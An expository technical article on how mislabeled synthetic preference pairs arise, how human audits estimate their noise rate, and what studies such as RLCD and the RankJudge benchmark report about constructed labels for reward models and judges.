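# Label noise in synthetic preference pairs and how much of it judge training can absorb

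## How constructed pairs get wrong labels, and how an audit measures it

A preference pair holds one prompt, two answers and a label that marks the better answer as chosen and the other as rejected. Label noise means that some pairs have the worse answer marked as chosen. This matters for reward models and judges, which learn from these pairs to grade the output of language models. A reward model gives each answer a single score. A judge is a language model that reads a prompt with two answers, usually writes out some reasoning, and then names the better answer. Developers use both to train other models and to evaluate them in place of people.

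In a reward model the label acts directly on the scores. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, set out the usual recipe, which rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns scores into the odds of winning a comparison. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The probability that the chosen answer y_w beats the rejected answer y_l is then

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

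The difference inside the brackets is the margin. Training minimizes −log P, so every pair produces a gradient that raises its own margin, with magnitude 1 − P. A wrong label therefore does the most damage where the model was already right. If the model scores the truly better answer two points higher, a correct label produces a gradient of magnitude 0.12. A wrong label on the same pair produces one of 0.88 in the opposite direction, about seven times as large. For a judge, the label determines which verdicts count as correct, and so which reasoning the judge learns to imitate.

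People can supply these labels, but human annotation is expensive. For a public dataset of about 40,000 pairs, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, used more than 6,400 annotators and asked for three to five judgments on each pair. Human labels also become outdated because they compare answers from older, weaker models, as Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) write in *Self-Taught Evaluators*.

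A constructed pair avoids both problems because the developer deliberately produces one answer to be worse, so the label follows from how the answers were made. The developer can damage a good answer, ask a weaker model, or tell a model to do the job badly. Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) used the last method in *PADMÉ* to build pairs for testing automatic evaluators. They instructed a customer-service agent to perform at a "bad", "ok" or "good" level on some criterion, such as friendliness, and labeled the run with the higher level as the better one. A thousand pairs cost $23.63, including two automatic filters.

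No person has compared the two answers at this point, so the label records only which answer was meant to be better. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues say only that the rejected answer in their version is "likely of lower quality".

### Three causes

One cause of wrong labels is an error in the chosen answer. A developer who makes a worse version of an answer assumes that the original was correct. Suppose a prompt asks how many days lie between 3 March and 3 April. The model's ordinary answer, which becomes the chosen one, is 30, based on the false claim that March has 30 days. The developer then asks for an unhelpfully curt reply and gets "31", which is correct but labelled as worse.

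When a task is hard, most chosen answers can be faulty. The benchmark used for Chang and colleagues' pairs has its own programmatic check of whether the agent completed the task. Runs on the banking tasks averaged 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1, so nearly all the runs marked as better also failed the check.

The damage may also leave the answer as good as before, or even improve it. Suppose the prompt asks for an explanation of why the sky is blue, written for a ten-year-old. The chosen answer derives the color from the fourth power of the wavelength. To build the rejected answer, the developer tells a model to strip out the technical detail. The rejected answer now suits the child better than the chosen one, so the label is wrong.

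The same programmatic check gives a rough idea of how often an instruction to do worse fails to make a run worse. Chang and colleagues kept 329 pairs for the criterion "task resolution" after both filters, yet the run meant to be better earned the higher reward in only 49 of them. The run meant to be worse earned it in nine, and the two runs earned the same reward in the other 271. The check is coarse, though, and an agent can fail it in both runs while helping the customer more in one of them.

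The third cause arises even when the construction works as planned, because the two answers can differ in a way that doesn't matter. Suppose a prompt asks for a name for a grey cat. A strong model suggests "Ash", a weak one suggests "Smoky", and "Ash" is labeled the better answer. This is more likely with easy prompts, since a weak model handles them well enough.

### Reversed or ambiguous, scattered or concentrated

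The date question and blue sky examples are reversed pairs, in which the rejected answer is better. The cat example is an ambiguous pair, in which neither answer is clearly better. A pair is also ambiguous if nobody can clearly identify its intended flaw.

Swapping the label of a reversed pair makes it a good training example, but swapping the label of an ambiguous pair doesn't help, because either label teaches a preference that does not exist. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) builds this distinction into a training method for models that learn from pairs without a separate reward model. The method gives each pair a degree of membership in three categories, "clean", "flip" and "tie". Training raises the model's margin on clean pairs, lowers it on flipped pairs and moves it towards zero on ties. One weakness is that the sorting relies on the margin of the model being trained, so a pair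 can be treated as a tie when one answer is better but the model cannot yet tell them apart.

Wrong labels also differ in where they fall. A random flip, in the definition of Shen and colleagues, swaps the chosen and rejected answers with a fixed probability p, whatever the pair contains. Experimenters inject noise of this kind to find out how much a model tolerates. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, object that errors in real annotation depend on what the annotator is looking at. They give every pair its own flip probability ε. If p is the true probability that the first answer wins, the probability that the label names it as the winner is

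(1 − ε)·p + ε·(1 − p).

The noise is random flipping when ε is the same for every pair and instance-dependent when ε varies. Xu and colleagues predict ε from the answers' length, their perplexity under a language model, and the margin between them. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, likewise expect more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. The simulation in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) is based on a similar premise, that pairs with close scores are more likely to be mislabeled.

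A 10% noise rate can do more harm when the errors are concentrated in one kind of pair. Suppose 100 labels in 1,000 are wrong, and 120 of the pairs involve arithmetic. Random errors would mislabel about 12 of those 120, and a model that sees enough arithmetic pairs can still learn which answers are right. If all 100 errors fall on the arithmetic pairs, five in six of their labels are wrong, and training on more data of the same kind reinforces the error.

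Constructed pairs look more like the second case. Six people checked 150 of Chang and colleagues' unfiltered pairs. The constructed label matched the human majority on 45 of 50 pairs about friendliness, 34 of 50 about task resolution and 31 of 50 about clarity of communication. It matched on 80% of the pairs that compared "good" with "bad", and 66% of those that compared "ok" with "bad". Some of this variation may come from the annotators, who may well find clarity harder to judge than friendliness. In *RankJudge* (2026), a generator of constructed conversations for testing judges, noise and ambiguity are also concentrated in the hardest pairs.

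### What an audit counts

An audit compares constructed labels with fresh human judgments. The auditor draws a sample of pairs, hides the labels and any sign of how the pairs were constructed, shuffles the order of the answers, and asks people which answer is better. Chang and colleagues followed this procedure with two panels of three annotators. Each panel judged 75 pairs using the same information that the automatic filters had received, and the panel's majority vote served as the reference label.

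The share of pairs on which people contradict the label is the raw disagreement rate, d. It is tempting to report d as the noise rate, but people make mistakes too. Let e be the true noise rate and a the probability that the human verdict is right. A contradiction arises in two ways: the label is wrong and the human verdict is right, or the label is right and the human verdict is wrong. So

d = e·a + (1 − e)(1 − a), and therefore e = (d − (1 − a))/(2a − 1).

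If an audit covers 1,000 pairs with 125 wrong labels, annotators who are right 90% of the time will on average catch 112.5 of the wrong labels and contradict 87.5 of the 875 correct ones. The audit then reports 200 wrong labels, or 20%, when the true rate is 12.5%, and nearly half of those 200 are annotator errors.

The correction depends heavily on a. The table applies it to the same raw disagreement of 20% and also gives the rate at which two annotators with accuracy a would agree if they erred independently, which is a² + (1 − a)².

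| Annotator accuracy a | Two such annotators agree | Noise rate e when d = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.5% | 16.7% |
| 90% | 82.0% | 12.5% |
| 85% | 74.5% | 7.1% |
| 80% | 68.0% | 0% |

The formula is older than language models. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive it for scores that come from judges. Their version allows two separate accuracies. Applied to an audit, q₁ is the chance that people contradict a wrong label and q₀ the chance that they accept a correct one, which gives

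e = (d + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Setting both equal to a gives the simpler formula. That simplification is reasonable when the annotators cannot see the label, but when they can, they may lean towards accepting it. Suppose they catch only 60% of wrong labels and reject just 2% of correct ones. A dataset with 12.5% noise would then show raw disagreement of about 9%, so the audit would understate the noise. This is a reason to be cautious about very clean results. In the audit of *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026), more than 98% of automatic labels on 200 scenarios agreed with human judgment, but the annotators saw each label and said whether it was correct. They also had the easier task of judging which side of a value conflict an option represents.

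The calculation depends on three assumptions. The first is that human errors are independent of label errors. This can fail in the invented date question, where a hurried annotator may trust the long explanation that ends in 30 and so repeat the label's error. The audit misses these shared mistakes, so the corrected rate comes out too low.

The second assumption is that a is the same for every pair, which is doubtful because some pairs are harder to judge than others. The third is that there are no ties. If annotators must choose, their choice on an ambiguous pair is effectively random and contradicts the label half the time. If a share t of the pairs is ambiguous, the formula gives t/2 + (1 − t)·e, where e is now the noise rate among the remaining pairs. A dataset with 20% ambiguous pairs and no reversed pairs would therefore appear to have 10% noise.

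The audit in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) gave annotators four options: the first answer, the second, a tie, and "both bad / cannot judge". With such a form, an auditor can report the shares of reversed and ambiguous pairs separately and apply the correction only to pairs with a clear winner.

Even when the assumptions hold, the corrected rate is less precise than the raw one. Its standard error is larger by a factor of 1/(2a − 1), which is 1.25 at 90% accuracy and 5 at 60%. Uncertainty about a adds further error. If the auditor checks 200 pairs, finds 20% disagreement, and knows that a is exactly 90%, the corrected rate is 12.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly plus or minus 7 points. If the 90% figure is instead an estimate from a trial on 100 pairs with known answers, half labeled correctly and half incorrectly, the variance formula of Lee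 and colleagues gives an interval of about plus or minus 12 points, which barely excludes a noise rate of zero.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites a finding from epidemiology that the corrected estimate can have a larger mean squared error than the raw one. The corrected estimate can also be negative, which happens when d is smaller than the annotators' own error rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to pairs of items from different peer reviewers, sets negative estimates to zero. Such a zero means only that the audit was too imprecise to detect any noise, so the labels may still contain some.

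### How reliable the human reference is

The audit's estimate depends on a, which nobody can observe directly when the true preference is a matter of judgment. Agreement between people is the usual substitute. Shen and colleagues cite baseline agreement of 76% for comparing summaries and 73% for answers to general instructions. If both people err independently and equally often, these figures correspond to accuracies of about 86% and 84%, lower than the 90% assumed in the worked example.

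Agreement on preference labels varies with who is judging, how hard the comparison is, and whether the judges have discussed it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that, on one subset of summaries, hired labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Agreement among the researchers fell to about 65% on the hardest comparisons and reached about 80% on the easiest. It rose to 95% on comparisons they had discussed, but those judgments were no longer independent. For general instructions, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives agreement rates of 72.6% among the labelers who produced the training data and 77.3% among a separate group.

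More recent agreement rates are no higher. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Agreement was higher on law and science than on the arts and daily life. People also sometimes contradict their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases.

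The weighted kappa of 0.89 that Wang, Zeng and colleagues report for HelpSteer3 seems to contradict this, but they computed it after keeping the three annotations per pair that agreed best and dropping pairs with large disagreements. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The figure describes the cleaned dataset well, but it doesn't measure how accurately an annotator would label a new pair in an audit.

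Using several annotators per pair helps a good deal if their errors are independent. Three people who are each right 84% of the time would then produce a majority that is right 93% of the time. There is some evidence that the gain is real. When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common label of three labelers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. It would have risen to about 78% if the labelers' errors were independent, and not at all if they were fully shared. The match with the 78% estimate is only rough because the figures behind it come from different subsets of the data.

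Chang and colleagues' audit reports enough to correct the raw disagreement for annotator error. The constructed label matched the human majority on 73.3% of the 150 pairs, a raw disagreement of 26.7%. Any two of the panel's annotators agreed 67.6% of the time on average, which implies that each was about 80% accurate and their majority about 89% accurate. The formula then puts the noise rate of the unfiltered pairs near 20%. Applied to the audit's confidence interval for the raw disagreement, it gives a range of roughly 12% to 30%, even if the majority's accuracy were known exactly. With one annotator per pair, the raw disagreement would have been about 32%.

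Some of that 20% probably comes from ambiguous pairs. The annotators had to choose a winner in every pair, and they split two to one on almost half of them. If a fifth of the pairs had no clear winner, those pairs would account for 10 of the 20 points.

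## Pairs built from opposite prompts, compared with human preferences (RLCD, 2023)

An early argument for constructing pairs was that it would reduce label noise. In 2023 the usual way to get preference labels without people was to ask a language model which of two finished answers was better. Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD* (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation), objected that the two answers were often too similar for the model to label reliably. They proposed generating one answer to be better and the other to be worse.

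### Two prompts, two answers, one label

RLCD makes two prompts from a conversation that ends with a user's message. The positive prompt adds a short description, such as "(harmless, helpful response)", just before the assistant's reply, and the negative prompt adds the opposite, "(harmful, unhelpful response)". A language model writes one answer to each prompt. The answer to the positive prompt becomes the chosen answer, and the other becomes the rejected one.

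Yang and colleagues wrote 16 pairs of descriptions for harmlessness, one pair for helpfulness and three for outlining stories. They applied these to about 40,000 prompts per task, and LLaMA models with 7 or 30 billion parameters (7B and 30B) wrote the answers. They then trained a reward model, which they call a preference model, on the answer pairs and used its scores to train LLaMA-7B by reinforcement learning.

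The positive prompt must be more likely than the negative one to produce the desired quality, but the two should otherwise be worded as similarly as possible. Any other difference between the prompts can also show up in the answers and predict the label. In preliminary experiments, prompts that mentioned politeness led the trained model to begin most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry", an easy way to raise its reward. Yang and colleagues removed many of those mentions.

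The construction can also fail, as some of the paper's randomly selected examples show. When a user asked how to vandalize a mailbox, the 30B model responded to the positive prompt by saying there were many ways to help, but it couldn't be specific. Its response to the negative prompt berated the user for not knowing right from wrong. The rebuke is arguably less harmful, which would make this a reversed pair. In another example, a user asked why the coldest weeks come after the winter solstice. One of the 7B model's responses said it was tired after a night shift, and the other complained about having to repeat itself. Neither addressed the question, so the pair is ambiguous.

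### Labeling two ordinary answers afterwards

The alternative is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. In the version introduced in Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), a model writes two answers to the same prompt. A separate feedback model receives the conversation, the answers marked (A) and (B), and one of 16 principles, such as choosing the less harmful answer. The probabilities it gives to the two letters, scaled to add up to one, become the label.

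Two answers to the same prompt are often about equally good. In one example from *RLCD*, a user wants to make a false accusation, and both RLAIF answers help. LLaMA-7B still gave one of them a probability of 0.577, a stronger preference than in about 60% of its labels.

A wrong label of 0.577 does less damage than a wrong constructed label. With a label of 0.577, the training loss is lowest at a margin of 0.31, so training stops widening the margin there. A constructed label is always 1, so training keeps widening the margin even when the pair is reversed. This difference doesn't explain RLCD's results, however. When Yang and colleagues rounded the 7B model's RLAIF labels to 0 or 1, GPT-4 still preferred the RLCD-trained model's answers on harmlessness in 85.3% of comparisons.

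### Easier pairs for more accurate labels

RLCD produces fewer pairs whose two responses are similar in quality, in exchange for more accurate labels. Such pairs can teach a reward model finer distinctions, but only if their labels are mostly correct. The paper analyzes this tradeoff in a simplified model in Appendix N.

Suppose every answer has a true quality. Answers to a prompt p vary around an average μ(p) with standard deviation σ_G. The RLAIF labeler perceives each answer's quality with a random error of standard deviation σ_D and picks the answer that seems better. If both distributions are normal, its label is correct with probability

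1/2 + arctan(σ_G/σ_D)/π.

Yang and colleagues set both standard deviations to 1, since the same LLaMA model writes and labels the answers. This gives 75%.

The accuracy of an RLCD label depends instead on m, the difference between the average quality of answers to the positive and negative prompts. The label is correct when the answer to the positive prompt is truly better, which happens with probability Φ(m/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The label is correct 50% of the time when m = 0 and 98% of the time when m = 3.

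More surprisingly, in simulations RLCD with m = 3 correctly labeled 57.4% of hard pairs, those whose true qualities differ by at most 0.2, compared with 52.8% for RLAIF. The prompts still carry information about these pairs because, when two answers differ by a small amount d, the expected order is exp(m·d) times as likely as the reverse, so the label is correct with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m·d)).

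The table adds a weaker contrast, m = 1, and the share of hard pairs, both calculated from the same model.

| | RLAIF | RLCD, m = 1 | RLCD, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, all pairs | 75% | 76% | 98% |
| Correct labels, hard pairs | 52.8% | 52.5% | 57.4% |
| Hard pairs as a share of all pairs | 11.2% | 8.8% | 1.2% |

With m = 3, hard pairs are about one-ninth as common as under RLAIF, and their labels are still not much better than chance. With m = 1, RLCD has almost no advantage. So the argument depends on how strongly the prompts separate the answers and how large the labeler's errors are.

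### What 2,000 human preferences can reveal

Yang and colleagues tested their reward models on 2,000 pairs that people had labeled for Anthropic. They also trained a separate reward model on human preferences and checked how often it agreed with the constructed and RLAIF labels. The first two columns below show results on the human-labeled pairs, and the last two show the separate model's agreement with the constructed and RLAIF labels.

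| Training pairs | Reward model agrees with people: harmlessness | Helpfulness | Labels agree with separate model: harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF, 7B | 35.6% | 60.6% | 44% | 56% |
| RLCD, 7B | 52.4% | 64.4% | 54% | 68% |
| RLAIF, 30B | 45.7% | 66.2% | 46% | 66% |
| RLCD, 30B | 55.9% | 66.7% | 60% | 74% |

The 52.4% accuracy measures how often the trained reward model agrees with human preferences. The model can be more accurate than its training labels, because random errors partly cancel out over thousands of pairs. It can also be less accurate, because the test pairs did not come from opposite prompts and may be harder to tell apart. Errors in the human labels lower the score further. This accuracy alone therefore doesn't give the noise rate of the training labels.

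The comparison between the methods is more informative, because they used the same conversations and starting model. RLCD's pairs produced a better reward model for harmlessness at both sizes and for helpfulness at 7B. The half-point difference on helpfulness at 30B is well within sampling error. Even the clear differences cannot be attributed to the labels alone, because the answers also differed.

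RLAIF scored 35.6% on harmlessness, probably because some recurring feature biased the 7B model's labels toward the wrong answer. Random flips in fewer than half the pairs would weaken what the reward model learns, but they would not make it consistently prefer the wrong answer. Yang and colleagues suspect that a small model asked for the "less harmful" answer may respond to the word "harmful" and choose the worse one. The labeling instructions also asked for some helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness.

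When Yang and colleagues added the worked examples from *Constitutional AI* to the labeler's instructions, RLCD lost its advantage at 30B. The RLAIF reward model reached 57.0% on harmlessness, slightly above RLCD's 55.9%. At 7B, it reached only 40.6%. The chat model trained on the 30B RLAIF labels, however, gave much the same empty, harmless reply to many questions.

The separate model's check comes closer to measuring the noise rate, though it is still a machine's estimate. The model disagreed with 46% of RLCD's harmlessness labels and 32% of its helpfulness labels at 7B, and with 40% and 26% at 30B. If it was right on 80% of pairs and its errors were independent of the label errors, the same correction for annotator error gives noise rates of about 43% and 20% at 7B, and 33% and 10% at 30B. At 75% accuracy, the two helpfulness rates would fall to 14% and 2%, while the harmlessness rates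 would barely change. So the harmlessness labels were probably very noisy, and the helpfulness labels much less so.

Under the assumptions in Appendix N, the estimates at 80% accuracy correspond to values of m between about 0.2 and 1.8. The appendix's theoretical result for the favorable case, m = 3, therefore describes a much stronger contrast than the prompts seem to have produced with LLaMA.

### Relabeling the same answers

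A better test of the labels keeps the answers fixed. Yang and colleagues had LLaMA relabel RLCD's pairs using the RLAIF instructions. They trained one model on each set of labels, and GPT-4 compared the two models' outputs on 1,000 examples per task. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won, with the model trained on the constructed labels listed first.

| Task | 7B | 30B |
|---|---|---|
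| Harmlessness prompts, judged on harmlessness | 86.0 to 14.0 | 54.6 to 45.4 |
| Harmlessness prompts, judged on helpfulness | 75.8 to 24.2 | 53.2 to 46.8 |
| Helpfulness prompts | 86.3 to 13.7 | 47.3 to 52.7 |
| Story outlines | 88.8 to 11.2 | 36.4 to 63.6 |

At 7B, labels based on which prompt produced each answer were much better than labels the model assigned afterwards by comparing the two answers. LLaMA-7B could write a better and a worse answer on request more reliably than it could tell them apart. This is a strong result because RLCD's pairs should be easier to label than two ordinary answers. At 30B, most of the advantage was gone, and the labels assigned afterwards were clearly better on outlines.

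That last result would be more convincing with human judges. In a separate comparison at 30B, GPT-4 preferred the RLAIF-trained model's outlines to the RLCD-trained model's by 64.1 to 35.9. People who rated 200 of the same comparisons slightly preferred RLCD and agreed with GPT-4 on only 59% of them, possibly because GPT-4 favored qualities in outlines that people did not.

### Stronger labelers, and stronger writers

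Current labeling models are far more capable than LLaMA-30B, and greater capability corresponds to a smaller labeling error (σ_D) in Appendix N. If σ_D falls from 1 to 0.25, RLAIF labels are correct on 92% of all pairs and 61% of hard pairs. The hard-pair accuracy is then higher than RLCD's 57.4% at m = 3, and RLAIF has far more hard pairs.

Stronger models are also better at writing good and bad answers when prompted. In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) paired an ordinary answer with one written under a positive or negative prompt, and had GPT-4o check the intended order. GPT-4o judged the order reversed in 11–15% of pairs written by Gemma-1-2B, 4–9% of those by LLaMA-3-8B and 1–3% of those by Qwen2.5-32B. These are GPT-4o's estimates, and they exclude ties, which made up another 7–14% of the pairs for the smallest model. RLCD uses a positive prompt for one answer and a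 negative prompt for the other, so its pairs should miss the intended order even less often.

Lin and colleagues also compared RLCD with RLAIF, using LLaMA-3.3-70B to label ordinary pairs. Across three models and three tasks, RLAIF produced the better chat model in seven of nine cases, with one tie. Its lead was only one to four percentage points, often within the variation between runs. Results for the reward models were similar. With LLaMA-3-8B, RLAIF's reward model agreed with human labels more often than RLCD's on harmlessness (71% against 65%) and summaries (82% against 78%), and slightly less often on helpfulness (76% against 77%). Lin and colleagues conclude that easy, clean pairs are not enough on their own. The two methods used different answers as well as different labels, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from better labels.

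Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) ran the closest recent counterpart to the relabeling experiment in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They built each pair from two Qwen models of the same family, labeling the 3B model's answer as chosen and the 1.5B model's as rejected. When GPT-4o relabeled the pairs, its labels matched the original ones on 80.5% of them. The changed labels had little effect on an 8B model's average across 11 benchmarks, which rose from 57.2 before training to 63.4 with the size-based labels and 62.9 with GPT-4o's.

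As in a human audit, the raw disagreement of 19.5% isn't the noise rate. GPT-4o may also share some of the labels' errors, for instance if it favors the larger model's more polished answers. Geng and colleagues also used a different training method, direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains the chat model on the pairs without a reward model, so their result may not carry over to reward models or judges.

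Their other experiments suggest that very close pairs are less valuable than RLCD's trade assumes, at least for DPO. Across 21 combinations of Qwen models, results generally improved as the average quality gap widened to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then leveled off. Constructed pairs can also be close in wording. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), a stronger model revises an existing answer, so the two versions share much of their text and differ mainly in what the revision improved.

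Accurate labels do not guarantee good training data, however. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that pairs from one larger and one smaller model can teach style instead of quality. If a stylistic feature appears in a share p_c of the chosen answers and p_r of the rejected ones, it predicts the label with accuracy

1/2 + |p_c − p_r|/2.

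If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, a judge can predict 75% of the labels from bullet points alone, even if every label is correct. RLCD's similarly worded prompts were meant to limit this problem, and using a single model for both answers also helps.

Curci and colleagues trained a 1B model on size-labeled pairs from several such combinations, and its average score on four benchmarks fell by 0.14 points. Training on the original dataset, in which a judge ranked answers from many models, raised it by 4.80 points. Some of that difference comes from the variety of answers rather than the judge, since drawing the size-labeled pairs from more models recovered part of the loss for most of the models they tested.

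Yang and colleagues suggested in 2023 that larger models might benefit from a mixture of constructed labels and new ones. The open model Olmo 3 was trained on a similar mixture, but of whole pairs. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that size-labeled pairs and GPT-judged pairs improved different skills, and that training on both worked better than training on either alone. Its developers also lowered the quality of the rejected answers in the GPT-judged pairs, because a larger contrast made training more effective.

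## A human audit of conversations with one injected flaw (RankJudge, 2026)

RLCD uses a negative prompt to get a worse answer, but the prompt doesn't specify the flaw. If the developer chooses the flaw and its location in advance, people can later check whether it is there. *RankJudge*, a benchmark generator from Layer 6 AI in Toronto, builds pairs of conversations this way to test judges. Its developers checked some of the labels by hand.

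### One document, two conversations, one flaw

Each pair starts from a reference document, such as a machine learning paper or a company's annual report. GPT-5.5 writes two conversations about it between a user and an assistant, each several rounds long. Every reply in the better conversation should be sound, while exactly one reply in the worse conversation should contain a flaw of a set type: self-contradiction, evasion, disorganization, a fabricated answer, a forgotten instruction, a failure to ask for clarification, or an unnecessary refusal.

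The simulated user also has a set style, such as skeptical, focused or vague. Both conversations use the same document and style, but the user's questions can differ, so the conversations are not strictly two answers to one prompt.

In one pair, the document is a paper about image generators, and the user asks whether certain indicator variables are learned or "just picked somehow". The flawed reply correctly explains how the method sets them, but then says the material doesn't show whether they take part in backpropagation, the step that computes how to adjust a network's weights. The paper explicitly says they do not, so the flaw is an unnecessary refusal in round two.

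The label has three parts: the better conversation, the round with the flaw, and the type of flaw. A judge scores a point only by getting all three right. Random guessing on a three-round conversation would succeed once in 42 attempts. A label with the right winner therefore still counts as wrong if its round or flaw type is wrong.

### The automatic checks

GPT-5.5 also served as the verifier. The coherence check tests whether the plans for the two conversations suit the document and the user's style. It removed 6 of 1,200 pairs. The adherence check compares the finished conversations with their plans to test whether the intended flaw appears in the intended round and nowhere else. It removed 163 more. The grounding check splits the assistant's replies into factual claims and tests whether the document supports each one. It removed another 210, leaving 821 pairs.

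Disorganization accounted for 130 of the 163 adherence failures, and only 44 of its 174 pairs passed. To create this flaw, GPT-5.5 has to present correct content in a confusing order. Too little shuffling leaves the reply clear, while too much tends to drop or distort a fact, which is a different flaw.

Using one model to both write and verify the pairs is a weakness, because the model may overlook its own mistakes. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the pairs instead, GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh place among 21 judges and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The developers attribute this to models favoring their own output. Shared label errors could also contribute, since a judge that makes the same mistakes as the writer will agree with the resulting wrong labels.

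The developers then ran all 21 judges on the 821 pairs and removed 118 that every judge got right or every judge got wrong, leaving 703. The removed pairs can't help rank the judges, but they matter for the noise rate because unanimous success suggests a correct label and unanimous failure suggests a wrong one. The published tables don't separate these two groups.

### What the 17 flagged pairs contain

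The developers labeled 120 of the 703 pairs as clean, ambiguous or noise. They flagged 17 (14%, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 22%) as ambiguous or noise. The 14% is not the share of reversed pairs, because the label has three parts. The table applies the audit's definitions to whether the winner is right, which is what matters for an ordinary preference label.

| What the annotator finds | Audit label | Is the marked winner better? |
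|---|---|---|
| The flaw fits more than one type | Ambiguous | Yes |
| The flaw is of a different type | Noise | Usually |
| The flaw is in a different round | Noise | Usually |
| The worse conversation has no clear flaw | Noise | Neither is clearly better |
| The better conversation also has a clear flaw | Noise | Depends on which flaw is worse |

Only the last case is likely to produce a reversed pair. The published tables combine ambiguous and noisy pairs and don't show how many pairs had the wrong winner labeled, so the number of reversed pairs could be from zero to 17. A judge trained only to name the winner would probably face much less than 14% noise from this source.

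In the tables, 11 of the 17 involve a failure to ask for clarification, although that type of flaw makes up only 19% of the 703 pairs. Self-contradiction and evasion account for two each, and disorganization and unnecessary refusal for one each.

A failure to ask for clarification is a flaw only if the user's question was ambiguous. None of the 17 flagged pairs used the vague user style, which is meant to produce such questions. In the other styles, GPT-5.5 had to write an ambiguous question for a user who was supposed to be, say, focused or skeptical. If the question came out clear, the assistant was right to answer it directly, and the "worse" conversation had nothing wrong with it. This would explain many of the 11 cases, and it would make those pairs ambiguous, in the sense used for ordinary preferences, rather than reversed. The coherence check's instructions list this conflict between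 user style and question as a reason to reject a plan, but the check removed only two of the 231 pairs of this type.

The 14% also applies only to pairs on which the judges disagreed. If all 118 unanimous pairs had correct labels, the rate among the 821 verified pairs would be about 12%. If all 118 had wrong labels, it would be about 27%. The true rate is probably closer to 12%, but 41 of the 118 involved a failure to ask for clarification, the flaw type judges found hardest, so the judges may well have all failed on some of these because the flaw was missing.

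### Was the sample random?

The paper's main text describes a uniform random sample of the 703 pairs, but Appendix C.3 describes annotators working only through a "candidate noisy slice", starting with pairs that nearly all judges got wrong or that split the judges evenly. If the appendix is right, 14% overstates the noise in the full set. The rate could be as low as 2.4%, if the 17 flagged pairs were the only faulty ones.

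The other evidence fits a random sample better. The sample must have included easy pairs, because the developers plot the audit labels against difficulty and find that the easier pairs were almost all clean. The audit also included the example about indicator variables. Five of the six judge responses that the paper prints for it are fully correct, including one from the second-weakest of all the judges, so a search for suspicious pairs is unlikely to have found it. The appendix may be a badly worded description of how annotators set priorities within their bundles of 20 pairs.

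The annotators saw the intended label, both plans, the verifier's results and the verdicts of all 21 judges. They first inspected pairs on which many judges disagreed with the label, and skimmed those on which the judges agreed with it. They were therefore more likely to find errors in hard pairs, even if errors were equally common in easy ones. Only one person checked each pair, so there is no agreement rate to use in correcting for annotator error.

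### How the difficulty ratings work

The developers rate judges and pairs on one scale, using the same Bradley–Terry model as reward models. Each judgment counts as a win for the judge if it gets all three parts of the label right, and as a win for the pair otherwise. Ratings are in Elo points, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The median pair with a missing request for clarification is rated 1525. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro (1959), should get such a pair right 92% of the time, and the weakest, gpt-oss-20b (762), about 1% of the time. The median pair with an unnecessary refusal is rated 849, and even the weakest judge should get it right 38% of the time.

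A wrong label raises a pair's difficulty rating because a judge that answers correctly is scored as losing to the pair. If the label names a flaw that isn't there, both strong and weak judges will usually fail to match it, and the pair will look extremely hard. Flagged pairs should therefore cluster at the top of the scale. The audit found that they do, although some of the pattern must come from annotators paying extra attention to hard pairs.

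When every judge has judged every pair, a pair's rating depends only on how many judges missed it, not on which ones. If the ten weakest judges miss one pair and the ten strongest miss another, both pairs receive the same rating, even though the first is probably hard and the second is probably mislabeled.

After dropping the 17 flagged pairs, the developers removed the hardest 5% of the remaining pairs from the published benchmark, which took out another 34 and left 652. If 14% of the 583 unaudited pairs are also faulty, that is about 83 pairs, and at least 49 of them would remain even if all 34 removed pairs were faulty, so the cut is too small to remove most of the noise. This hardly matters for ranking judges, since their order is almost identical with and without the hardest 5%.

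### Using the strong judges' disagreement

The pattern of failures can help separate hard pairs from wrong ones. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks, four of which test judges and reward models. They describe the chance that a model of ability θ agrees with the label as

P = L + (U − L)·σ(k(θ − b)),

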